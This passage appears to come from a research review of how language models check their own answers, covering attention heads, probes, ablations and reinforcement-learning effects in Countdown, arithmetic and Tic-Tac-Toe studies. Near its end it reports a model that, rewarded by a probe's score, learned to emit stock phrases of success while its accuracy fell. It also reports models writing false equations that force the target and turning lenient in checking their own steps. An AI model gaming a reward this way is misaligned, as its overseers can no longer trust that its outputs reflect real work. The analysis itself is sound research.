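The slope measures how quickly the model's preference for "invalid" over "valid" changes with that activation. If the activation is 5 with the error and 2 without it, and the slope is 0.1, the estimated effect is 0.3. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all the edges at once. The estimates can be wrong where the true relationship between the activation and the preference is curved.

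The researchers then ranked the edges and added them to a circuit until it reproduced the model's preference to within 1 percent. Each circuit contained about 100 to 900 edges, less than 0.1 percent of the total when edges at different tokens are counted separately. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the 53 edges that appeared in the circuits for all eight templates were almost enough on their own to detect errors in the final sentence. Most of the important edges were in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer.

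These circuits contain the attention heads that Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads. Qwen2.5-1.5B reads 13 as two tokens, and every sum in the data is between 10 and 19, so the first digits always match. Head 2 in layer 12 links the second digit of the final answer to the second digit of the equation's result. Its attention is high if the digits are the same and low if they differ. Other heads in these related models attend strongly when the numbers differ, but it's unclear whether the Countdown model has heads that respond to a mismatch.

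A comparison like this requires a component that combines the two numbers. Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, prove a similar point about steps in a path, and their argument carries over to numbers. Suppose a model scores each attempt by adding a value f for the result and a value g for the target, and accepts it if the score is above some threshold. It should accept a result of 28 for target 28 and a result of 34 for target 34, and reject the two crossed cases. But the scores of the two matches add up to the same total as those of the two mismatches:

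[f(28) + g(28)] + [f(34) + g(34)] = [f(28) + g(34)] + [f(34) + g(28)]

So both matches can't be above the threshold while both mismatches are below it. An attention head avoids this problem because its score multiplies a query from one token by a key from another. A gated neuron can also multiply two readings.

### The same mistake twice

A model that only compares the two written numbers should miss an error that appears in both places, such as 5 + 8 = 16 followed by "Jane has 16 apples". Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this with 1,000 pairs per template:

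| Model | Error in the equation only | Same error in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 60.53% | 12.39% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 98.99% | 3.37% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 87.67% | 12.27% |
| Phi-3-Mini-4k-Instruct | 89.51% | 40.98% |

The model trained for mathematics fell furthest, from nearly perfect to 3 percent. When the researchers cut the text off at the equals sign, all four models completed every equation correctly, so an inability to add doesn't explain these failures.

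To test whether the consistency heads cause the failures, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a solution with the repeated error. They replaced the attention patterns of six of these heads with 3.1 times the patterns from a prompt that had the error only in the equation. The model then detected far more of the repeated errors. Changing a few heads also improved detection in the other three models, and two heads were enough in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

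This is good evidence that the heads control the verdict, but it doesn't show that the model found the arithmetic error. The new attention patterns came from a text in which the two numbers disagreed, so they added a mismatch signal to a text that had no mismatch. Multiplying the patterns by about three also pushed the heads outside their normal range, since a head's attention weights usually sum to 1.

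### Why the correct sum arrives too late

The models can add, but they don't use the correct sum to check the written one. Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute this to the check happening before the hidden states fully represent the correct sum. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the six consistency heads that compare the numbers are in layers 12 and 13 of 28, while linear probes could reliably decode the correct sum only from the upper layers.

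An attention head in layer 12 can read earlier tokens only in the states they had on entering layer 12. If the correct sum first appears in layer 20 at the equals sign, a head in layer 12 can't read it from there, even when processing later tokens.

The researchers tested this explanation by adding the hidden state from layer 22 at the first digit of the equation's result to the hidden state in layer 1 at the second digit. At the first digit, the upper layers should represent the correct next digit, which is the only digit that varies in this data. The change raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on repeated errors by about 81 percentage points without greatly reducing its accuracy on errors in the equation alone. So the model can use the correct sum in its check if the sum reaches the lower layers.

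Among the other models, the same kind of intervention worked well in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3 but improved Llama only modestly. Llama doesn't split numbers into digits, so the intervention can't have worked in quite the same way in that model. Phi-3 represents the correct sum in its middle layers more clearly than the others and also detects the most repeated errors, which fits the explanation. But Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also has some of this information in its middle layers, and it detects the fewest. The preprint of *The Validation Gap* applied the explanation to current models in general, but the published version applies it only to smaller language models.

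### Why matching can be enough in Countdown

In Countdown, the model calculates the result after 560 / 20 = and writes the digits of 28. These digits become input tokens, so the result is available from the first layer onwards. When the model reaches the bracket, the target and the result are both in the text, and heads in the middle layers can compare them without redoing the arithmetic.

This would explain how a check halfway up the network can work so well. The three heads that disable the check when turned off are in layer 17 of 36, at about the same relative depth as the consistency heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The same explanation would also account for the model rejecting 87 - 38 - 3, since the number in the text was 113.

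The link is an inference across two studies, and nobody has tested whether the Countdown heads behave like consistency heads. The studies differ in several ways:

- Bertolazzi and colleagues used instruction-tuned models, which developers had trained to follow requests. Lee and colleagues trained theirs by reinforcement learning on one puzzle.
- The instruction-tuned models judged solutions that the researchers supplied, while the Countdown model judges its own attempts.
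- The supplied solutions only add two single-digit numbers. Countdown uses all four operations and larger numbers.
- Consistency heads compare two numbers within a solution, while the Countdown model has to compare a result with a target in the prompt.

The instruction-tuned models' failures don't show that the Countdown model would fail the same test, because reinforcement learning could have taught it to recompute the sum as well as match numbers.

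### What a matching check would accept

A matching check is reliable only if the model calculates its results independently of the target. A model that has seen the target can write it after the equals sign without doing the sum. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives an example with the numbers 261, 278, 194 and 229 and the target 406. The model submitted 261 + 278 - 229 + 194 = 406, although the expression equals 504 and the puzzle has a valid solution, 194 + 229 + 261 - 278. This model had almost completely stopped reasoning and wrote no verdict, but a matching check would have accepted its answer.

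*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes the same failure in models that write one equation per step. If an early step leaves no way to reach the target, the model can't go back, so it writes a false final equation that gives the target as its result. An earlier study named this behaviour the "regretful compromise".

Feng and colleagues measured how much a matching check can miss. They trained single-layer transformers on three-number Countdown puzzles and used a separate program to accept or reject each answer. The program required a well-formed series of equations ending in the target, but didn't check the arithmetic or whether the numbers were available. After a rejection, the model could try again, up to 100 attempts in total.

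The program returned a wrong answer, or none at all, on 59 percent of puzzles. The model averaged only 1.1 attempts per puzzle, so the program accepted nearly every answer the model wrote. The check caught few errors because these models almost always ended with the target, whether or not their equations were true.

The researchers then trained other models to write a special token after a false equation, which made the program discard the attempt. This reduced failures to 51 percent. The program returned answers with false arithmetic on 26 percent of puzzles and answers with unavailable numbers on 24 percent. The examples of errors in training contained only false results, so it isn't surprising that answers with unavailable numbers still got through.

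The model that Lee and colleagues trained behaves differently. In the printed traces it often makes mistakes, but it writes numbers such as 113 and 66 instead of forcing the result to equal the target. Its training may explain this. The accuracy reward depends on the true value of the submitted expression, so a model that forces a result and submits it doesn't earn that reward. This could produce a model that calculates results without forcing them and then only compares them with the target, leaving the reward program to recompute the sum. But neither the training rewards nor the traces show that the model learned to work this way.

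### Checks that need the model's own knowledge

Comparing a result with a target in the prompt is context-based verification. Lee and colleagues speculate that the model also uses similar regions of its hidden states for prior-based verification, which relies on its general knowledge, but they don't know where those regions would appear in other tasks.

In Countdown, the model can check whether a result equals the target, or whether it has used a number twice, by comparing numbers in the text. But to catch an error such as 87 - 38 = 116, it usually has to be able to subtract. The evidence from Countdown mostly concerns the comparison with the target, which is probably the easiest of these checks.

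A knowledge-based check is harder because the same knowledge produced the answer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) argue that if a model's confidence comes only from the process that selected the answer, it will always be highest for that answer and can't reveal a mistake. The model needs a second signal that is at least partly independent of that process. In Countdown, the target number provides one. Kumaran and colleagues found evidence that language models have an internal one. Hidden activations were better than a model's stated confidence at predicting which errors it would detect, and they also predicted which errors it could correct.

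In arithmetic, this second signal could be a trace of the correct sum. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave the two-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 additions of three-digit numbers and trained small classifiers on its hidden state at the equals sign. In the last layers, the classifiers identified the first digit of the correct sum more than 90 percent of the time, on a set of problems where the model got half the answers wrong. Classifiers could already identify the two numbers at layer 5 but could identify the sum only in much later layers, so they weren't simply doing the addition themselves.

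Other classifiers predicted whether the model was about to make a mistake, with 80 to 90 percent accuracy inside worked solutions. In those solutions, they performed close to chance until about layer 15 of 26, so this signal also appears only in later layers. A check in the middle layers couldn't use it without some way to get it from those layers.

Correcting the errors was difficult even with a detector. Sun and colleagues used one to flag 200 steps, 178 of them wrong, and asked the model to redo each one. The best prompts corrected about 12 percent of the wrong steps and left all 22 right ones unchanged.

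Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a similar gap in Qwen2.5-3B, the base model for the Countdown study. On mathematics problems, a probe separated right from wrong solutions with an AUC of about 0.95. But when asked to rate its confidence, the model averaged 4.55 out of 5 for its wrong solutions, almost as high as the 4.87 for its right ones.

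Part of the probe's success may come from detecting hard problems, since it had an AUC of 0.79 after only the first step, often before the model could have made its mistake. Difficulty isn't the whole explanation, though, because on 18 problems that the model solved only some of the time, the probe still gave wrong solutions a higher average error score than correct ones (0.48 compared with 0.28).

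Yuan and colleagues then tried to improve the model's reasoning by removing the probe's error direction from its hidden states. Accuracy rose from 53 to at most 56 percent, and fell to 47 percent at the strongest setting. They also replaced hidden states with an equal mix of the originals and states from a correct solution, which reduced accuracy from 65 percent to zero. They conclude that the signal reflects errors but doesn't control the reasoning. The removal result supports this better than the mixing result, because states from another solution also contain information about that solution's text and numbers, and mixing them in could disrupt the model whether or not the error signal controls the reasoning.

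## What reinforcement learning adds to a check the base model already had

Yuan and colleagues' probe could separate right from wrong solutions using Qwen2.5-3B's hidden states before any reinforcement learning. The model may therefore have been able to check its answers before the Countdown training began. To find out, the researchers compared the trained model's weights with the base model's, then switched off the same heads in both.

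### Weights that barely changed

*Comparing Verification of R1 and Base Models*, a March 2025 blog post from the Countdown project, compares the weights that matter for verification, including attention heads and GLU output vectors. Corresponding weight vectors in the two models always have a cosine similarity of 1, to the precision given, and their lengths usually differ by less than 0.00001. The post cites an earlier study that found similarly small changes after preference training.

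Training therefore didn't build these parts from scratch. But both measures are insensitive to small changes, which can add up. Suppose a neuron's gate row has 2,048 weights of size 0.02, and training shifts each by 0.00005, half of them towards zero and half away from it. The cosine similarity is then 0.999997 and the length changes by about 0.000003, so the row would look unchanged. But if every entry in the hidden state has size 1 and the same sign as the corresponding shift, the gate reading changes by 2,048 × 0.00005, or about 0.1. Random shifts of the same size would typically change it by only 0.002. Many such changes across 36 layers could alter the model's behaviour considerably.

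Something did alter it, since accuracy rose sharply in Zhou and Li's similar run.

### Switching off the same heads in the base model

The blogger also tested whether the base model needs the same heads. The blogger showed the base model attempts written by the trained model and asked whether each was correct, allowing only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. In the printed example, the numbers are 79, 17 and 60, the target is 36, and the attempt is 79 - 60 + 17 = 19 + 17 = 36. The blogger then compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" with and without the 29 heads chosen earlier from attention plots.

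Switching off the heads affected the base model's judgement too, and the post concludes that both models use the same mechanism. The base model judges finished sums, so worse arithmetic can't explain the effect. It also answers in words other than "this" and "not", so the heads must do more than support the trained model's stock phrases. But the post describes no control with randomly chosen heads. The printed attempt is also correct, so a general shift towards "No" would look the same as a failed comparison.

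In a test closer to their main experiment, Lee and colleagues showed the base model five worked Countdown examples in the trained model's format. The base model then solved new puzzles in the same style, including the verdicts. Switching off the target-attending heads disrupted verification in nearly every case, counting partial disruptions, where the model then corrected itself. Switching off only the three heads in layer 17 disrupted verification less often than it had in the trained model.

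Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing check and concentrated it in a few heads. They compare this with a 2024 study by Prakash and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning a model to track entities in a text mainly strengthened a mechanism it already had.

### Whether training concentrated the check

The first half of this hypothesis has good support, because the base model's check depends on the same broad set of heads. The evidence for concentration is much weaker, mainly because Lee and colleagues chose the three heads by experimenting on the trained model.

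Suppose five heads supply a match signal totaling 12 units in each model. Heads A to E contribute 4, 3, 3, 1 and 1 units in the trained model and 1, 1, 3, 3 and 4 in the base model, so the signal is equally concentrated in both. If a researcher picks the best three heads in the trained model (A, B and C) and removes them from both models, the trained model loses 10 units and the base model loses only 5. Removing C, D and E from the base model would have removed 10. To compare the models fairly, the researcher has to repeat the search in the base model and count how many heads must be removed to eliminate as much of the signal.

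The weight comparison makes the result harder to interpret. The score used to select the three heads depends only on the weights of the heads and the valid neurons. If the neurons' gate and up weights changed as little as the weights in the blog post, the score would rank the heads almost identically in the base model. In that case, the three heads must be less decisive in the base model because of something the score doesn't capture, such as where the heads attend or how later layers respond to them.

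The prompt could explain the difference, because only the base model saw five worked examples, which contain other targets and verdicts. Its heads may have divided their attention among these, or the model may have judged new attempts partly by their resemblance to the examples. Lee and colleagues could have tested this by giving the trained model the same five examples and switching off the three heads again.

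A lower success rate doesn't always mean that more checks still worked, because with some heads switched off, the model sometimes abandoned the format altogether, and Lee and colleagues counted these cases separately.

A stronger test would use the same prompt and the same search on checkpoints saved during training. If the number of heads needed to disable the check fell steadily, that would be good evidence that training concentrates the check in fewer heads. The fall would have to be large, because changing one setting of the score moved the number from 3 to 15 in the trained model alone.

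### New heads under other kinds of training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) conclude in *Thinking Sparks!* that training for reasoning produces new specialised heads, which seems to contradict Lee and colleagues. They compared mathematics models from the Qwen family before and after three kinds of training: GRPO, supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, and distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. For each model they built a circuit with a variant of edge attribution patching, and called a head "emergent" if it appeared in the circuit only after training.

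Supervised fine-tuning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model added many heads, mostly in the middle and later layers. About half appeared within the first 100 steps, and most stayed. GRPO added only a few at a time, which appeared and disappeared as the reward rose and fell, and the final set was small. Park, Jeong and Kang conclude that GRPO mostly makes better use of existing pathways, so they largely agree with Lee and colleagues about reinforcement learning. But when they applied GRPO to Llama-3.2-1B, many more heads appeared after step 500, spread over the early and middle layers.

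The way the circuits were built casts some doubt on how new the emergent heads are. The method needs a pair of texts, and the two models got different pairs. For the original model, the main text was an answer in its own style ("To determine ...") and the contrasting text was an answer in the reasoning model's style ("Okay, so I have this problem ..."). For the reasoning model, the two were swapped. Some emergent heads may therefore respond to the style of the text. A head can also count as new because its connections rose from just below the cutoff to just above it.

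Their ablations of two distilled models show how hard it is to separate new heads from old ones. They switched off roughly five to ten heads at a time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two years of AIME (a mathematics competition), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and AMC (an easier mathematics competition).

| Model and heads switched off | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
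|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B, heads only in the new circuit | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B, heads only in the old circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 7B, none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B, heads only in the new circuit | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B, heads only in the old circuit | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |

In the smaller model, removing heads that had supposedly dropped out of the circuit lowered scores on GPQA and AMC more than removing the new heads did. In the larger model, removing the new heads improved three of the four scores. Each AIME has 30 problems, so the drop in score from 30.0 to 26.6 is a single problem. Removing heads from a circuit for trivia questions reduced all four of the smaller model's scores to zero, so a drop in accuracy is poor evidence that a head specialises in reasoning.

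The researchers also took heads that had emerged after 100 steps of GRPO and changed their strength in the original model. Halving their strength cut the model's AIME 2024 score from 13.3 to 3.3 percent, so these heads probably did something useful before training. On MATH, another mathematics test, the score rose from 56 to 60 when the heads were strengthened by 30 percent, but it rose to 63 when their strength was halved. These mixed results make it hard to assign the heads a clear function.

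### Old information in a new arrangement

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, studied information rather than heads. They used GRPO to train three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play Tic-Tac-Toe. The game has 5,478 legal positions, so they could compute the best moves in each. The trained models chose a best move in 27 to 76 percent of positions, depending on the model and setup. The original models did so in 0.4 to 8.0 percent, even when the researchers forced them to use the right format.

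Nagar and Tan then trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-1.5B at the last token of the prompt. The table shows the probes' AUC at a middle layer.

| Property of the position | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Early, middle or late in the game | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Strategic situation, such as a forced block | 0.686 | 0.684 |
| Shared pattern in a row, column or diagonal | 0.861 | 0.856 |

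Training neither added nor removed information that the probes could detect, but it changed which properties stood out. Nagar and Tan mapped the hidden states to two dimensions and measured how well each property separated the positions along the map's main axis. They used the F-statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. F fell from 5,285 to 316 for whose turn it was and rose from 274 to 2,330 for the stage of the game. Such maps distort distances, so the probe results are stronger evidence.

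The improvement in play may not have come from reorganising the middle layers. Nagar and Tan took 100 pairs of positions with different best moves and copied the hidden state at the answer token from the first position to the second. At layer 25 of 28, this made the model choose the first position's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without patching and 12 with a state from an unrelated position. Patching at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. This shows that the move is settled late at that token, but a state so close to the output carries the decision almost regardless of how the model reached it.

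The Tic-Tac-Toe probes were also applied to hidden states from before the model had written any reasoning, whereas a Countdown verdict comes partway through the reasoning, after the model has produced a result to check. If the Tic-Tac-Toe models worked out the strategic situation as they wrote, the probes would have missed it, which would explain how play could improve so much while the strategic information the probes detected stayed the same.

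Recognising that a Tic-Tac-Toe game is over resembles the Countdown check. The model only has to find a completed line or a full board in the prompt, much as the Countdown model only has to find its result among the given numbers. Qwen2.5-1.5B recognised 97.8 percent of finished games at the first saved checkpoint, while its choice of moves improved gradually. If the Countdown check is equally easy to learn, most of the training may have gone into searching for solutions.

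### Reading correctness before and after training

The most direct measurement on Countdown comes from *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project for Stanford's CS 224R. Yeung and Ramaswamy started with a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B that someone else had fine-tuned on worked Countdown solutions, so their baseline is not the raw base model. They trained it for 100 steps with a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO, and its accuracy on a 50-problem test rose from 28.6 to 53.5 percent.

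On 406 other problems, they trained probes to predict whether the model's next submitted answer would be correct:

| Where the probe reads the hidden state | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|
| End of the reasoning | 0.904 | 0.980 |
| Confident phrases such as "this works" | 0.887 | 0.852 |
| Random points in the reasoning | 0.562 | 0.562 |

After reinforcement learning, correctness was easier to detect at the end of the reasoning, but the signal was already strong beforehand. A probe trained on the earlier model also scored 0.953 on the later one, so much of what it relied on was in place before reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that training strengthens an existing signal. But the model's answers changed too. If the later model's remaining mistakes were more obvious, such as abandoned searches, they would be easier to detect with a probe even if the model had become no better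 at checking.

The confident phrases are the closest match to the Countdown verdicts, and the AUC for these phrases fell slightly. This may be because the trained model had stopped making its most obviously false claims of success, leaving the harder cases. The project doesn't test this explanation.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried to improve the answers by pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction at the end of the reasoning. Compared with a random push, this changed accuracy by -7, +2 and -3 percentage points at three strengths, on only 97 examples. Making a model more confident at the end of its reasoning can't correct the arithmetic it has already done, so this result doesn't conflict with the earlier steering experiment by Lee and colleagues, which changed what the model wrote about a sum.

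Another run used the probe's score as the reward in place of the usual one. Over 100 steps the score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the share of correct answers fell from 57 to 32 percent. A second run, starting from the fine-tuned model, shows how this can happen. Every response came to contain at least three kinds of stock phrase, such as "step by step" or "this works", compared with 15 percent of responses under the normal reward. The probe had partly learned to recognise the style of correct solutions, and the model learned to produce that style without the mathematics.

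### Fewer correct steps rejected, more wrong steps accepted

Unlike these studies, *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, measures how often the written verdicts are right before and after training. Yu and colleagues trained transformers with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters from scratch on multiplication and Sudoku, first by imitation and then with GRPO. The models label each of their own steps as correct or incorrect and retry any step they label incorrect.

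The paper proves when this helps. Let μ be the chance that a proposed step is correct, e₋ the chance of rejecting a correct step, and e₊ the chance of accepting a wrong one. If the model can retry without limit, the share of accepted steps that are correct is

μ(1 - e₋) / [μ(1 - e₋) + (1 - μ)e₊]

This is greater than μ exactly when e₋ + e₊ is less than 1, so any check better than guessing helps. Suppose 80 percent of proposed steps are correct, and a poor check rejects 40 percent of correct steps and accepts 50 percent of wrong ones. The share of accepted steps that are correct rises to 0.48 / 0.58, or about 83 percent. The chance of getting all ten steps of a problem right rises from 10.7 to about 15 percent.

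The theorem assumes that a wrong step can never lead to a correct answer and that a rejection doesn't make the next attempt worse. In practice, a rejection may be a sign that the step is hard for the model. Yu and colleagues show that the limit on e₋ is stricter in that case.

Reinforcement learning did not simply make the checks more accurate. The table shows the percentages for multiplication problems with six to eight digits, where each step has one label.

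| | 4M, before | 4M, after | 16M, before | 16M, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps rejected | 23.6 | 1.8 | 13.9 | 1.1 |
| Wrong steps accepted | 2.4 | 55.5 | 1.4 | 9.3 |
| Accuracy without checking | 56.9 | 73.6 | 65.2 | 75.2 |
| Accuracy with checking | 62.2 | 77.0 | 76.7 | 81.1 |

After training, the 4-million-parameter model accepted more than half of its wrong steps. Its overall accuracy still rose because it proposed better steps. Checking added less to accuracy than before training, 3.4 percentage points in this model, down from 5.3, and 5.9 in the larger one, down from 11.5. Across the paper's experiments, the rate of rejecting correct steps fell by more than 5 percentage points in 25 cases, and in 20 of those the rate of accepting wrong steps rose.

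Yu and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of attempts during training. Each rejection of a correct step uses up an attempt, so a model can earn more reward with a lenient check than with a strict one. To test the effect of such rejections, they replaced the 4-million-parameter model's checks with accurate ones and added errors. Checking was optional, and the replacement checks accepted 10 percent of wrong steps. The model came to check about 60 percent of its steps when the replacement checks rejected 10 percent of correct steps, but it stopped checking when they rejected 40 percent.

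The incentives differ in Countdown, where accepting a wrong result usually loses more reward than rejecting a correct one. Training might therefore make the check stricter. To test this, researchers could take the model at several points in training, compare every result it writes with the target, and count both kinds of error.

### Better information without better verdicts

Yeung and Ramaswamy found that correctness became easier to read from hidden states, while Yu and colleagues found that written judgements mostly traded one error for another. Both can be true, because a model may represent an error without acting on it. This may have happened in 490 responses from Yeung and Ramaswamy's project, in which the model submitted a correct answer and then replaced it with a wrong one. Their probe gave an average score of 0.86 before the correct answer and only 0.15 just before the wrong one,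 so the model wrote the new answer even though its hidden state indicated that it was probably wrong. Reinforcement learning had little chance to correct this, since the training responses ended at the first answer.

The Tic-Tac-Toe probes, by contrast, didn't improve. Nagar and Tan tested fixed facts about a position before the model began to reason, while Yeung and Ramaswamy tested the model's answer after it had finished. Training can make information about the answer clearer by improving the reasoning, even if the model reads the prompt no better than before.

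These training runs all mainly rewarded the final answer or move, with no separate reward for an accurate verdict. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) tests such a reward. The researchers collected a model's own solutions, labelled them with an automatic checker, and rewarded the model for judging them correctly. Training on this task alone also made the model better at solving problems, and combining it with ordinary training helped further. Yu and colleagues saw a similar benefit from imitation. Learning to label steps raised their smallest model's accuracy on hard multiplication from 2.0 to 52.7 percent, even when it didn't use the labels to reject anything.

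A reward for accurate verdicts would be easy to add to Countdown, because a program can compare each written result with the target. Training two models from the same base, one with this reward and one without it, would show whether rewarding the check directly makes it more accurate. Repeating the search for the smallest set of heads in both models would then show whether a more accurate check also depends on fewer heads.

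## The same test in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model

The first version of Lee and colleagues' paper covered only the Countdown model. They expected the findings to hold in other models because the hidden states of different language models often have similar geometry. In the revised version, they tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model with nearly five times as many parameters. It has similar output vectors, and its check also seems to depend on heads that attend to the target. But Lee and colleagues had to switch off hundreds of heads to disrupt the check, and even then the model usually corrected its verdict a moment later.

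### A model that learned by imitation

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek made the 14-billion-parameter model by training Qwen2.5-14B to imitate about 800,000 examples that R1 had produced for training smaller models. R1 is much larger and was trained partly by reinforcement learning. The 14-billion-parameter model had no reinforcement learning of its own, so reinforcement learning could have influenced its check only through the text that R1 wrote.

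The model also had no special training on Countdown, so it doesn't write "(this works)" or "(not 28)" by default. Lee and colleagues gave it the same kind of prompt they had given the base model, with five puzzles solved in the Countdown model's format. It solved new puzzles in that format, so the researchers could find its verdicts with the same text search.

### Carrying the probe to a larger model

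The search for valid vectors starts from a probe. Lee and colleagues didn't train a new one but converted the Countdown model's probe with Emb2Emb, a method from *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025). The old probe doesn't fit the larger model directly, because its vectors have 2,048 numbers and the larger model's hidden states have 5,120. But the two models share a vocabulary, so every token has a vector in each. Emb2Emb takes 100,000 tokens and finds the matrix A that minimises

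sum over tokens of |A × (small model's token vector) - (large model's token vector)|²

Multiplying the old probe by A gives a probe for the larger model.

Suppose the small model has two dimensions and the large one three. The vectors for "yes" and "no" are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the small model, and (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) in the large one. A matrix that maps both words' small-model vectors to their large-model vectors also turns the probe (1, -1), which is "yes" minus "no" in the small model, into (2, -1, 0), which is "yes" minus "no" in the large one. With 100,000 tokens, no matrix can match every token exactly, so the method uses the one with the closest overall fit.

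An earlier study, *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023), used a similar map to move a steering matrix from GPT-2 large to other models. Lee, Weber and colleagues tested Emb2Emb on steering vectors for behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy. In most cases, vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters affected the 8-billion-parameter model much as its own vectors did. Lee, Weber and colleagues didn't test Qwen models, and the token vectors of the Gemma 2 family matched one another poorly.

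Some models also store two vectors for each token, one for reading it and one for scoring it as a possible next token. In the Llama models that do this, only the scoring vectors lined up with the other models. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* lists the 3-billion-parameter model as using one set for both purposes and the 14-billion-parameter model as having two, so the choice of set matters for the larger model. The Countdown paper refers only to "(un)embeddings", which could mean either set.

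The converted probe can also miss some of what the larger model represents about success, because the matrix can reach at most 2,048 of that model's 5,120 dimensions. The Countdown model has a probe for each of its 36 layers, but the larger model has 48, and Lee and colleagues don't explain how they paired the layers.

Training a probe directly on the larger model would have avoided these problems, and the labels were available because the model already wrote its verdicts in a known format. Comparing the two probes would have shown how much of the "solved" direction the models share. Lee and colleagues also don't report steering the larger model with the converted probe, so it is unknown whether that direction influences the model's verdicts.

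### Output vectors with familiar meanings

Lee and colleagues used the converted probe to pick out GLU output vectors, as they had in the Countdown model. The table shows some of the vectors they list, with Chinese words translated.

| Output vector | Words it promotes |
|---|---|
| Layer 32, neuron 497 | "success", "succeeded", "favorable" |
| Layer 32, neuron 13572 | "successfully", "solved", "achieved" |
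| Layer 37, neuron 5399 | "equal", "same", "equals" |
| Layer 30, neuron 10150 | "no problem", "harmless", "unchanged" |
| Layer 31, neuron 5164 | "fails", "failed", "did not" |
| Layer 37, neuron 7636 | "inappropriate", "insufficient", "not enough" |
| Layer 44, neuron 12793 | "not" in several languages, including German, Dutch and Portuguese |

These vectors are all in the second half of the network, like most of the readable ones in the Countdown model. The link between success and English is harder to see here because all six positive vectors in the full list promote Chinese words too.

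The method makes this resemblance more likely, which weakens it as evidence. Emb2Emb matches each word in one model with the same word in the other. If the Countdown probe is close to a mixture of words like "yes" and "exactly", the converted probe will be close to the same mixture, and a search for the nearest output vectors will tend to find ones that promote such words. Most language models of this size probably have some neurons for "success" and "not". A stronger test would record whether these neurons become active after correct results and inactive after wrong ones. Lee and colleagues show activations only for the Countdown model.

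### Hundreds of heads instead of three

Lee and colleagues lowered the threshold for target-attending heads from 10 to 5 percent of a head's attention because the worked examples make the prompt longer. They then ranked these heads by the same weight-based score as before and looked for a smaller set that would disrupt the check.

| | Countdown model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads in total | 576 | 1,920 |
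| Attention threshold | 10% | 5% |
| Target-attending heads | 33 (5.7%) | 552 (about 29%) |
| Smaller set that disrupts the check | 3 (0.5%) | 351 (about 18%) |

Switching off the 351 heads disrupted verification almost every time, if partial successes count. The score cut the number of heads needed by only 36 percent, compared with 91 percent in the Countdown model. Changing the number of valid neurons in the score strongly affected the Countdown result, but in the larger model the results stayed the same above 200 neurons.

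Ablating 351 of the 552 heads had a higher success rate than ablating all of them. Lee and colleagues conclude that not all target-attending heads, or not all their interactions, help with verification. Some of the other 201 heads may normally push the verdict towards "not". The larger ablation may also have broken the format more often, which would lower its success rate because Lee and colleagues count those runs separately.

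The figure of 351 heads is best read as an upper limit on the number that must be removed to disrupt the check. A much smaller set might also work, and the search could easily have missed it, because in the Countdown model the size of the set depended heavily on how the heads were ranked. The ranking in the larger model also relies on valid neurons chosen with a converted probe. If the conversion was inaccurate, the important heads may be scattered through the ranking, and the researchers would have had to remove many irrelevant heads to reach them all.

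If the larger model really has no small controlling set, reinforcement learning may not explain the difference, because the 14-billion-parameter model also differs from the Countdown model in size, in the range of tasks it learned and in its prompt. The base model's result, where the same three heads mattered less, does suggest that reinforcement learning concentrated the check in the Countdown model. *Light-R1* (2025) trained the same distilled 14-billion-parameter model on 3,000 more examples and then applied GRPO. Repeating the search just before and just after that GRPO stage would be a better test, because it would compare models of the same size and ancestry.

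### A second chance to check

Most of the successes in the larger model were partial. With the heads off, the model first marked a correct solution as wrong, then corrected itself, writing "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." The Countdown model occasionally corrected itself too, but it usually kept searching.

Counting partial successes makes "almost always" a generous description. If an ablation makes the model reject all 100 correct solutions, but the model accepts 80 of them in the next sentence, the ablation still scores 100 percent even though the model has failed to recognise only 20 solutions.

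Lee and colleagues take the recovery as a hint that the larger model has a larger verification circuit. They may be right, but a simpler explanation is that the same heads produced the recovery once they were switched back on. In the test on the Countdown model, Lee and colleagues switched off the heads only when a verdict in the fixed format was about to appear. If they did the same here, the heads were working again by the time the model wrote "Wait" and could then have detected the match between 62 and 62 that they could not signal a few tokens earlier.

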